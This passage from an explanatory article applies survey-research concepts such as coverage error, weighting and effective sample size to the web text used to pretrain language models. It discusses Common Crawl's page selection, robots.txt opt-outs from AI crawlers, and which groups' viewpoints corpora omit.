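# Coverage error in pretraining corpora: whose viewpoints web-scale data leaves out, and what correction can do

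## What a pretraining corpus covers, in the terms of survey research

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web. Some people write there every day, while others never do or write on sites that block the programs that collect pages. A corpus can therefore hold trillions of tokens and still leave out much of what people think and how they talk.

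A pollster draws a sample from a list called the sampling frame. When the list omits part of the population that the poll is about, survey researchers call the mismatch coverage error, a problem they have studied for most of a century. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on language models in social research, applies the idea to training data: views that circulate widely online shape a model's output more than views voiced offline.

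### How a corpus comes together

To enter a pretraining corpus through the web, text must first be on a page that anyone can open, which excludes conversation, letters and private messages. A crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, must then find the page's address and fetch it. The people building the corpus extract the text from the page's code and run language identification, software that labels each page's language, so they can drop unwanted languages. Quality filters, which are rules or trained classifiers, discard more pages, and deduplication removes copies. Finally, the builders mix what remains with other sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and decide how much of each to train the model on.

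These steps involve a lot of judgment, as one widely used corpus shows. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes how the nonprofit lab EleutherAI made Pile-CC, the web portion of its 2020 training set. EleutherAI took raw pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive, and removed everything that was not in English. It then trained a classifier to favour pages resembling those that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted at least three times. EleutherAI decided how close the resemblance had to be based on how much text it wanted, and no step required knowing who had written a page.

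### The Literary Digest poll and total survey error

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots to 10 million people to predict the presidential election, a case Matthew Salganik retells in his textbook *Bit by Bit*. About 2.4 million ballots came back, roughly a thousand times the sample of a modern poll. They pointed to a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide.

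The magazine had taken its names mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. In 1936 the people on those lists were richer than other voters and more inclined towards Landon. The target population was everyone who would vote, and the frame was the 10 million names. The poll suffered from undercoverage because voters without a telephone or a car belonged to the target population but were missing from the frame. It also suffered from nonresponse bias, because only 24% of the people who got a ballot returned it, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so. Sampling error, the one kind that a poll's margin of error usually captures, was zero because the magazine wrote to everyone on its list.

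Total survey error, as Salganik describes it in *The total survey error framework*, separates errors of representation (who is in the data) from errors of measurement (what researchers infer about them from the data). Each kind of error has a systematic part, bias, and a random part, variance. If the same survey were run a thousand times, variance would be the scatter among the results, and bias would be the distance from their average to the truth. Adding respondents to a survey, or tokens to a corpus, reduces the variance but does not necessarily reduce the bias.

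### From survey errors to corpus errors

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts the framework to digital traces, which are the posts, clicks and profiles that people leave on online platforms. Nobody asked these people a question, so there are no respondents in the usual sense, and the platform serves as the sampling frame. A pretraining corpus is also a collection of traces, so the table extends the mapping to it.

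| Stage | What goes missing or gets in | Nearest survey term |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and publishing | People who never write in public; speech and private messages | Undercoverage |
| Finding pages | Pages that no crawler knows about | Undercoverage |
| Choosing pages to fetch | Known pages that do not fit the crawl's quota | Sampling error |
| Asking for access | Sites that opt out of AI training or charge for reading | Close to nonresponse |
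| Filtering | Pages that software mislabels or scores as poor | Processing error |
| Copying and mass production | Duplicates, spam, machine-written pages | Overcoverage |
| Mixing sources | Weights that miss their purpose | Adjustment error |

The filtering row fits least well. In a survey, a processing error, such as miscoding a written answer, affects only the answer. The respondent stays in the sample, so survey methodologists classify the error under measurement. A corpus filter removes the whole page, and also removes the author if they have no other page in the corpus. Sen and colleagues call the equivalent problem in platform data "user selection error". A researcher who searches for posts about a president by surname may miss teenagers as a group, because they use other words for him. A filter that learned "quality" from one community's favourite pages can likewise exclude people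 who write differently, and for them the effect is indistinguishable from undercoverage.

The term "overcoverage" also has to be stretched to fit a corpus. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) defines it in the standard way, as units in the frame that do not belong to the population. If the population is people, spam and machine-written pages count as overcoverage. Repetition is a related problem, and Common Crawl reports that its monthly archives hold fewer distinct texts than page captures. Deduplication removes the copies, but it also reduces a statement that ten thousand people each reposted to a single copy. It does little about a thousand machine-written pages that make the same point in different words.

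A survey counts each respondent once, before any weighting, whereas a corpus counts tokens, so people who write more have more influence and people who write nothing have none. Sen and colleagues describe the same effect on Twitter, where a sample of posts over-represents the most active users. They also point out that someone who has an account but never posts on the topic is effectively the same as someone who never joined.

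### Common Crawl and how it picks pages

For most open corpora, the sampling frame is in effect Common Crawl. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded the nonprofit in 2007 to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only large search companies then had. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Earlier use is now also a reason to keep using it. BigScience, an international project to build an open model, added Common Crawl text partly because leaving it out would have undermined comparisons with earlier models.

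Common Crawl put its November 2026 crawl at 2.2 billion pages. Each crawl starts from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion entries in August 2023, so the crawler must choose. It ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

Here $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links needed to get from domain $y$ to domain $x$. A hundred domains that link directly to a site add 100 to its score, and a hundred more that are two links away add 50. The score affects whether the crawl includes a domain and how many of its pages the crawler may fetch. Pages the crawler has never fetched, or has not fetched recently, get extra points.

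In the mailing-list thread *URL seeds?* (2024), Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel described the crawl as a stratified sample, with domains as the strata and each domain's centrality determining its sample size. In a textbook stratified sample, the statistician knows every unit's chance of selection and can correct for it afterwards. Those chances are probably not known for Common Crawl. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the pages from a site as a randomly selected subset, but Baack, who interviewed the main crawl engineer, reports that the crawl takes the highest-ranking addresses. Pages missing from the database have no chance of selection.

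Links measure the attention of people who run websites. Baack concludes that the rule makes domains of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) gives some indication of the size of the effect. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Visiting hosts in order of centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .sk or .org) compared with visiting them in random order. The narrower selection also did little to improve quality. Across ten classifiers that builders use to select text, the centrality order found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as the random order. A crawler given each host's quality in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many.

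Nobody can say how much of the web all this leaves out, because nobody has a list of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which samples from Common Crawl to study machine-written pages, points out that the web is not an enumerable population. A researcher can draw pages from one crawl with known probabilities and still not know what the crawl is a sample of. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that it covers a "very, very small" share of all existing addresses.

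Comparing repeated crawls can partly show how much of the web each one misses. Suppose each crawl catches a random fraction $c$ of the live pages, and a fraction $\alpha$ of pages survives from one year to the next. A page in this year's crawl then appears in next year's with probability $c\alpha$, and in the following year's with probability $c\alpha^2$, so both numbers can be estimated from the overlaps between crawls. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) applied this method to a separate archive of German academic sites, and found that each crawl caught about 46% of the pages it could have reached and that 27% of addresses disappeared within a year. However, the method wrongly assumes that all pages are equally easy to catch. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) found that both that archive and Common Crawl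 better fit a model with a core of well-linked material that appears in every crawl and a surrounding shell that changes between crawls. Pooling many months of crawls, as corpus builders do, recovers some of the shell but also collects the core repeatedly.

### How a refusal turns into undercoverage

A site can keep Common Crawl out with two lines in its robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages named crawlers may fetch. From Common Crawl's side this looks like nonresponse, because the address is in the database but the site refuses the crawler's request, much as a household might refuse an interviewer. A survey organisation can count its refusals and study who refuses.

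When a company later builds a corpus from the archive, its frame consists of the pages that Common Crawl fetched, which do not include the refusing site. The site's nonresponse at the first stage becomes undercoverage at the second. The archive includes the robots.txt files that the crawler collected, so a careful builder could recover part of the record of refusals, but anyone who starts from an already filtered text corpus has none of it.

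Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured the effect in Slovakia, where the national registry publishes every registered domain. Lawenda took a random sample of 10,000 of the 493,505 domains and checked them against a list of Slovak domains from Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler by name made up 2.75% of the reachable sites missing from the list and 0.35% of those on it, so anyone counting refusals from the list would miss about a third of the country's opt-outs from AI training. Lawenda concedes that this is close to true by definition, since a crawler cannot record a site that blocks it.

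Refusal does not explain most of the Slovak undercoverage, counted by sites. Only about 26% of the reachable sites in the sample were on the list, and more than 97% of the missing ones had not blocked the crawler by name. Refusal could account for a larger share of the missing text, because popular sites opt out far more often than obscure ones.

### Whom should a corpus represent?

All of these errors are relative to a target population, which corpus builders rarely name. The same corpus can miss most of one population and little of another. In a hypothetical country of 2,000 adults, half speak a language with almost no written form and half speak the dominant language. Of the 1,000 dominant-language speakers, 400 write on the public web, and a corpus includes all 400. If the target is every adult in the country, the corpus misses 80% of it. If the target is speakers of the dominant language,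 it misses 60%. If the target is the 500 speakers a company expects to use its model, 350 of whom write online, it misses 30%. If the target is the country's 20 leading experts, 19 of whom publish online, it misses 5%.

"Representative" also has several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish between a miniature of the population, in which every group has the same share as in the population, and coverage, which requires only that every relevant group appear. This is a looser sense of "coverage" than the one used in survey research. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, add a third meaning from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 applied the word to the method of sampling. Under his definition, a sample can be lopsided as long as the chances of selection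 are known. Web corpora don't meet this standard, however varied their contents, because those chances are unknown.

There are serious arguments against wanting a representative corpus. A model that answers questions about drug doses needs pharmacology, and a proportionate share of lay opinion would make it worse. A representative sample of the web would be mostly junk, and Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would be of lower quality. A fully representative sample of humanity is impossible, as Chasalow and Levy explain, because it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables at once. Even if it were possible, it would do little for small groups, since a language with one speaker in ten thousand people would get one token in ten thousand. Some people also do not want to be in the corpus.

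Part of this is right, but the impossibility argument applies only to the miniature, and we can notice that a group is absent without having a perfect one. The argument from expertise assumes that builders can tell who is well informed, but in practice they have relied on stand-ins such as Reddit votes or resemblance to Wikipedia. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, cite evidence that such filters select against text from "poorer, less educated, rural areas". That may matter little for pharmacology, but it matters for subjects such as what a drought does to a herding village, where the villagers are the experts.

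Some uses also require a representative corpus. Researchers have begun to use language models to estimate how people would answer a survey, and *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) derives its guarantees by assuming that the training data are a random draw from the target population. The paper calls this assumption an idealization and describes real corpora as convenience samples. The objection from consent is harder to answer, because where people have refused to let their data be used, builders may have no right to make a more representative corpus.

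Desai and colleagues suggest judging corpora by the standards of archives, which do not claim to represent society in miniature. Archivists decide what is worth keeping, a step they call appraisal, and are expected to record where each item came from and why they kept it. They have also written extensively about "silences", the people and events that a collection omits by accident or design. Corpus builders appraise too, mostly by algorithm and to improve performance on later tasks, but most corpora carry little or no information about where a text came from. Gaps also persist when corpora are reused. C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, comes from a single crawl of April 2019, and others have copied it many times since.

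### Missing groups and missing viewpoints

A corpus can leave out a group and still include its opinions if the people it covers share them. The *Literary Digest* poll would have had the same coverage error but no coverage bias if people without telephones had voted like people with them. Similarly, night-shift nurses may write very little online, but if they think about pay as other nurses do, their view can reach the corpus through what their colleagues write.

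A viewpoint can also be missing from a corpus that includes the people who hold it. Sen and colleagues give the example of conservatives who keep their opinions to themselves on a platform they regard as hostile. These users are in the frame and may post every day about other things, so counting authors would not reveal a gap. The error is one of measurement, because the text does not record what its authors believe. Text about a group may also misrepresent its members' views, since outsiders may have written most of it. An audit that traces pages to their authors can therefore show that a group is scarce, but showing that a viewpoint is scarce requires a measure of opinion from outside the corpus that includes people who never post.

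## The arithmetic of missing people and what weighting can recover

Missing people distort an average more when there are more of them and when they differ more from everyone else. Survey researchers have a short formula for this distortion. With a small change, the formula also covers text, where one person may write a thousand times as much as another. It also helps explain why weighting corrects some distortions but barely reduces others.

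### The bias of a mean

Let $y$ be 1 for a person who holds some view and 0 for a person who does not, so that the mean of $y$ is the share of people who hold it. Let $u$ be the share of the population that the sampling frame omits. The population mean is then a mix of covered and uncovered people:

$$\bar Y = (1-u)\,\bar Y_{\text{cov}} + u\,\bar Y_{\text{unc}}$$

A researcher who sees only the frame reports $\bar Y_{\text{cov}}$. Subtracting the population mean leaves the coverage bias:

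$$\bar Y_{\text{cov}} - \bar Y = u\,(\bar Y_{\text{cov}} - \bar Y_{\text{unc}})$$

Suppose the frame omits 10% of people, and 40% of those omitted hold a view that 60% of the rest hold. The estimate will be 60%, which is 2 points above the true figure of 58%. With 10% of people missing, the error cannot exceed 10 points, however much their views differ from everyone else's.

Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, point out that the same sampling frame has a different bias for every question. They also suggest that the bias may not fall as the offline population shrinks, because the people still offline may become less like everyone else. In European surveys from 2010 to 2019, the bias fell for most of the variables they examined, but it remained more pronounced for age, education and life satisfaction.

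Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) gives a sense of how large coverage bias usually is. It compared an American panel's results with and without the roughly 18% of members who answered by mail because they could not or would not take surveys online. Of 406 survey items, 279 changed by one percentage point or less. With 18% missing, a one-point bias corresponds to a gap of five or six points between online and mail respondents. Nine items changed by five points or more, all of them about technology. For example, daily internet use was 82% among online members and 69% in the full panel. Among people over 65, the difference in daily internet use was 35 points, and online members were also 10 points more likely to feel very safe walking after dark.

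Political preferences hardly differed between the two versions of Pew's panel, but Pew had weighted both to the same population totals, including party affiliation, which would hide part of any political difference. The result also may not apply to a corpus, where the uncovered share is probably much larger than in a web panel because many people who are online publish little there.

### When people count by the token

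Let $w_j$ be the number of tokens that person $j$ contributes to a corpus, which is zero for anyone who is absent. If we pick a token at random and ask whether its author holds the view, the expected answer is the token-weighted mean. Its distance from the population mean is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j y_j}{\sum_j w_j} - \bar Y \;=\; \frac{\overline{wy} - \bar w\,\bar Y}{\bar w} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,y)}{\bar w}$$

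where bars denote averages over the whole population, including people who wrote nothing. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this result for survey weights, and token counts can take their place. If every $w_j$ is either 0 or 1, it reduces to the coverage formula above.

A corpus can therefore badly misrepresent how common a view is even when nobody is missing. Imagine a village of 100 people in which ten write 1,000 tokens each and ninety write 10 each. If 70% of the heavy writers and 40% of the others hold the view, its true share is 43%, but the people who hold it write 67.5% of the tokens.

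If everyone in the village wrote ten times as much, the covariance and the average would both grow tenfold, so the error would stay at 24.5 points.

The formula treats every token as evidence of its author's view, although most text is irrelevant to any particular question. For a given question, $w_j$ should count only the tokens relevant to it. This restriction may well increase the covariance, because people with strong opinions on a subject tend to write more about it.

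### Why size does not cure bias

Meng's paper is best known for a version of this formula that separates the quality of a dataset from its size. Let $R_j$ be 1 if person $j$ is in the data and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the fraction of the population in the data. The error of the mean is $\operatorname{Cov}(R,y)/f$. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

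$$\bar Y_{\text{data}} - \bar Y \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_y$$

Meng calls $\rho$, the correlation between being in the data and holding the view, the data defect correlation. The middle term shrinks as the data cover more of the population, and the last term, $\sigma_y$, measures how much people differ on the question. If the recorded answers are true, the identity is exact however the data came about.

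To see what a biased dataset is worth, we can ask how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well. A random sample of size $m$ has a mean squared error of about $\sigma_y^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

With data on half of a country and a correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would regard as negligible, the result is 400, whether the country has one million people or one billion. Random sampling avoids this because its $\rho$ shrinks as the population grows. For the roughly 230 million eligible American voters of 2016, a random sample would typically have had a $\rho$ of about 0.00005.

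Meng estimated from a large election survey that the correlation for reporting support for Donald Trump in 2016 was about −0.005. He guessed that all the polls from the last weeks before the election had together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the combined polls are about as accurate as a random sample of 400 voters. The usual formula would give them a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the appropriate margin is about 5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

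Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has $R=1$. The calculation requires an outside benchmark, such as the official count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with that count. A survey of Facebook users by the research group Delphi collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 respondents per wave was off by 4 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

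The Facebook survey had many responses, but its effective sample size fell below 10 in April. As a rough check, $\sigma_y^2$ is 0.25 for a question that splits people about evenly, and dividing it by the square of the survey's error gives $0.25/0.17^2$, or about 9. The Axios–Ipsos poll recruited its panel by drawing postal addresses at random, and gave people without home internet a tablet and a connection.

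The paradox also appears outside the United States. In India, the same Facebook programme collected about 25,000 responses a week. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found these equivalent to a random sample of two. A smaller telephone survey did better, but its 2,700 responses were equivalent to only nine, so even a survey with a probability sample can give poor estimates. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with a benchmark vaccination rate and found that 24 gave estimates that were significantly too high and five gave estimates that were significantly too low.

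*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the people behind the Facebook survey, objects that no single number can summarise whether a survey suits every purpose, and that theirs was meant for tracking trends. They have a point, because a bias that stays constant cancels out when we subtract one month's estimate from the next. Yang and colleagues found that effective sample sizes rose when they estimated changes over time, or differences between women and men, instead of overall levels.

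But this works only if the bias stays constant, and in the American data it did not. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey also overstated the growth in vaccination. Similarly, a skewed corpus may be a better guide to whether a view is spreading than to how common it is, as long as the mix of people writing has stayed about the same.

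### What weighting recovers

Survey researchers usually weight responses before publishing a mean. If young people make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, researchers give each young respondent more weight. The following example shows what weighting can and cannot fix.

In a country of 1,000 adults, half live in cities and half in the countryside. In the cities 90% are online, and in the countryside 50%. Online and offline adults hold a certain view at the same rate in the cities, but at different rates in the countryside.

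| Group | People | Share who hold the view | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, online | 450 | 60% | 270 |
| Urban, offline | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Rural, online | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Rural, offline | 250 | 20% | 50 |

Of the 1,000 people, 475 hold the view, so the true share is 47.5%. Of the 700 people online, 395 hold it, or 56.4%. The coverage bias is 8.9 points, even though the data include everyone who is online.

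Post-stratification divides the sample into cells, takes the mean of each, and weights the means by the cells' known shares of the population. Here that gives half of 60% plus half of 50%, or 55%. Weighting removes 1.4 of the 8.9 points.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer as post-stratification. It weights each person by one divided by their chance of being in the data, so the weight is $1/0.9$ in the city and $1/0.5$ in the countryside. A rural person then counts 1.8 times as much as an urban one.

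The remaining 7.5 points come entirely from the countryside. They are the product of its share of the population (0.5), the share of its people who are offline (0.5) and the gap between its online and offline residents (30 points). In general, if cell $g$ makes up a share $P_g$ of the population and the data miss a fraction $u_g$ of it, the error after post-stratification is

$$\sum_g P_g\,u_g\,(\bar Y_{g,\text{cov}} - \bar Y_{g,\text{unc}})$$

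This is the original coverage formula, applied within each cell. Weighting removes the bias that comes from having the cells in the wrong proportions, but not the bias within each cell. No choice of weights for the two cells can recover the true figure, because any weighted average of 60% and 50% lies between them and the true figure is lower than both. In a large country with these percentages, data from everyone online would give an estimate as accurate as one from a random sample of about 31 people before weighting and about 44 after it.

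Weighting recovers the truth if two conditions hold. Every group must have some chance of inclusion, because zero people multiplied by any weight is still zero. Within each cell, the people who are present must resemble those who are absent. Which condition fails depends on how we draw the cells. If we divide people into urban and rural cells, both cells contain someone, but the rural people present do not resemble those absent. If we split these cells again by internet access, each becomes uniform, but the two without internet access are empty.

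We cannot tell from the online data whether the conditions hold. If 50% of rural people offline had held the view, the same share as online, the truth would have been 55% and weighting would have recovered it exactly, but the data from the 700 people online would have been identical. Weighting can also make the estimate worse by giving more influence to people online whose views differ from those of their offline neighbours. If 80% of rural people online held the view and still only 20% of those offline, the truth would be 55%, the raw online mean 67% and the weighted mean 70%.

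How well weighting works on real populations varies a great deal. Dever, Rafferty and Valliant (2008) report an encouraging case in *Internet Surveys*. They took a Michigan telephone survey on health that had asked about home internet access, dropped the respondents without it, weighted the rest, and compared the results with the full survey. Weighting reduced coverage bias to undetectable levels for most of the 29 health measures. But the test isolated coverage from every other problem, because everyone in it had already answered the telephone survey.

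Weighting does worse when people also choose whether to take part. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested a range of adjustments on samples of volunteers against 24 benchmarks from federal surveys. The best removed about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method, and adding political variables to the basic demographic ones helped. Bradley and colleagues note that the Household Pulse weighted on education and race and still missed vaccine uptake by more than 10 points. Web text is closer to these cases than to the Michigan one, because people choose whether to write.

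The weights can also rest on faulty information. In the Indian vaccine survey, 84% of respondents were men, and weighting for gender reduced this only to 66%, compared with 52% in the census. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gender on Facebook profiles, which determined the weights, often did not match the gender people gave in the survey. People in India often share phones and accounts. The weights did not include education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of adults.

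Linguists can apply the same methods to text if they know who produced it. Sönning (2026), in *Benchmarking sample-based estimates to population values*, uses an invented sample of 200 speakers, only a fifth of them women. A new word form appears in 10% of the observations, but weighting the four combinations of age and gender equally raises the estimate to 15%, the correct figure for a population with equal numbers in each. Sönning could do this because the data recorded each speaker's age and gender and each speaker contributed one observation. For a web corpus, a builder would have to identify each author, adjust for how much each one wrote and then look up the size of each group in the population. Few web pages carry enough information even to identify the author.

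### The price of large weights

Weighting also makes an estimate noisier, because the result comes to depend heavily on a few people. A standard approximation by the survey statistician Leslie Kish puts the cost in terms of sample size:

$$n_{\text{Kish}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{CV}_w^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the survey weight of respondent $i$ and $\mathrm{CV}_w$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Equal weights do not reduce the effective sample size. In the example above the weights vary modestly, so the 700 people online give an effective sample size of about 643.

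Weighting reduces precision much more when a large group is nearly absent. Suppose half the population supplies only 100 of 10,000 respondents. Each of the 100 needs a weight of 50, so one person with unusual views counts as 50 such people. The others need a weight of about 0.5, and the weighted sample is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 396.

Statisticians often cap the largest weights for this reason, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. Inverse-probability weights are particularly fragile when the probabilities are estimates. A person whose true chance of being included is 1 in 100, but whose estimated chance is 1 in 1,000, gets ten times the proper weight. For a web corpus, all of these probabilities would be estimates.

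Kish's formula measures only the variance that weighting adds and doesn't account for bias. Bradley and colleagues report that the Household Pulse's weights inflated its variance by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8, which leaves roughly 16,000 effective responses out of 75,000. That would still be a very large poll, but its error of 14 points is typical of a simple random sample of about a dozen people.

### Skewed mixtures and absent text

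So far the quantity of interest has been a mean, but during pretraining a language model learns conditional distributions rather than a single average opinion. It learns how likely each possible next token is given the preceding text, and that text often reveals a good deal about who is writing.

A simplified picture treats the corpus as a mixture of different kinds of writer, $z$. After a context $c$, an ideal model would give a continuation $x$ the probability

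$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\,P(x \mid z, c), \qquad P(z \mid c) \propto P(z)\,P(c \mid z)$$

The term $P(z)$ is the share of the corpus that each kind of writer produced, and $P(c \mid z)$ is how likely such a writer is to produce the context. Suppose herders wrote 1% of the text. If all writers are equally likely to produce a prompt, herders' continuations get a weight of 1%. If a herder is 500 times as likely as any other writer to produce it, that weight rises to about 83%.

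A skewed mixture is therefore less damaging to a language model than to a poll, because the right prompt can bring out a minority viewpoint that the corpus contains. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), a review of attempts to use models as stand-ins for groups of people, describes a proposal to use such prompts to correct the "skewed marginals" of pretraining, meaning the overall shares $P(z)$.

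Giving herders' text more weight in training would mainly change the answers to neutral prompts. If the weights raised their share from 1% to 10%, answers to a neutral prompt would draw on herders 10% of the time instead of 1%. For the revealing prompt, the figure would rise from 83% to 98%. The default matters because most users do not say whose view they want. Researchers have tested both reweighting the training data and prompting models with personas.

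No value of $P(z)$ helps if the corpus has no text from which to learn $P(x \mid z, c)$. In the urban and rural example, a model trained on text from everyone online could, given a rural prompt, estimate that 50% of country people hold the view. The true figure is 35%, because only 20% of offline rural residents hold it, and they wrote none of the training text. If asked to answer as one of them, the model will still produce fluent text, but it has to draw on the nearest material available, such as what their online neighbours wrote and what outsiders wrote about them.

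A model's guess about the views of people missing from its corpus may sometimes be good. The corpus might include survey reports on people without internet access, or enough facts about herding for a capable model to work out what herders would want. But fluency is not evidence that an answer is right, and even a correct prediction can mislead. *Recalibrating the Compass* cites work showing that models often predict how people vote mainly because the prompt includes their party or ideology, which nearly determines the answer. A model can therefore predict a group's votes without ever having encountered the group's own reasons.

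In practice, a group can also fall between skewed and absent, with some pages in the corpus but too few to estimate its views reliably. The equation describes an ideal model with unlimited data and capacity, whereas a real model estimates every distribution with the same set of parameters. If a group left only a few pages, the model may fill the gaps with patterns from the majority. The problem is similar to a survey cell with three respondents, which gives an unreliable mean. Giving those pages extra weight increases their influence on the model but adds no information about the group.

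For anyone who wants an estimate of opinion, a small amount of outside data can do what weighting cannot. One method, prediction-powered inference, uses a model to simulate answers for a large number of people and collects real answers from a small sample of them. The average difference between the real and simulated answers in the small sample then serves as a correction to the large simulation:

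$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is a simulated answer and $y_i$ a real one. If the simulation is 9 points too high, the real answers will be 9 points lower on average, and the correction will remove the error. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tested corrections of this kind on an American diet survey and an opinion panel, and found that as few as 100 human responses, about 1% of a full survey, could reduce bias to within 5%. The small sample has to include the people whom the corpus omits, since a sample of 100 volunteers from the web would have the same coverage error. The method corrects the estimate but doesn't change the text the model produces.

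## Robots.txt audits: which sites withdraw from AI crawlers

Websites that refuse AI crawlers can be counted, unlike most people missing from a pretraining corpus, because their refusals usually appear in robots.txt files, which anyone can read. Researchers have collected these files from millions of sites. News publishers and heavily visited sites refuse much more often than ordinary ones, so a corpus that respects the refusals loses some kinds of writing faster than others.

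### How a site addresses a crawler

A robots.txt file sits at the root of a website and contains groups of rules. Each group opens with a crawler's name and lists the paths it should not fetch. To keep OpenAI's training crawler off the whole site, the owner writes a group for GPTBot that covers every path. A group headed by an asterisk applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own. An owner who bans all crawlers with an asterisk and then adds a group that keeps GPTBot out of one folder has therefore, perhaps unintentionally, allowed GPTBot to crawl the rest of the site.

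AI companies use different crawler names for different purposes, which *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sorts into training, search and user requests. OpenAI collects training text with GPTBot, indexes pages for its search results with OAI-SearchBot, and uses ChatGPT-User to open a page when someone asks the chatbot to read it. CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler, whereas Google-Extended is a robots.txt label with no crawler of its own. Sites can use it to restrict how Google's generative models use their pages, but Google's search crawler still fetches them.

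An owner can therefore refuse training and stay visible in AI search, but only 18 of the 569 startup websites that Mehri and colleagues examined blocked at least one training crawler, and three blocked a search crawler. Startups want people to find them. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of visibility in AI answers, so their customers presumably want the same.

To block a particular crawler, site owners also have to know its name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of the websites audited blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but did not block ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic runs.

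### What the file cannot enforce

The technical standard for robots.txt states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler can still download a forbidden page. A new rule also doesn't remove text that has already been collected. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, point out that Common Crawl applies each site's rules only at the time of crawling, so its older archives still hold pages from sites that have since opted out.

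A blocked site's text can also reach training data even when every crawler obeys robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes a site that blocks GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User. If OpenAI trains on its users' chats, the site's text can enter the training data through those chats.

The largest organisations seem to comply with robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules. In one of these, Kim and colleagues put test files on their own servers. Mehri and colleagues' summary of that study says that compliance varied with the type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. Some of the violations came from programs that used another crawler's name. Such a test would not detect a program that passes itself off as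 an ordinary browser.

### A year of refusals

Longpre and colleagues provide the historical baseline. They studied the domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora derived from Common Crawl, using archived copies to track each site's robots.txt monthly from January 2016 to April 2024. They sampled the roughly 4,000 domains that supplied the most tokens and, separately, 10,000 domains drawn at random from those present in all three corpora. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if the domain fully blocked a crawler from at least one of seven organisations: five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

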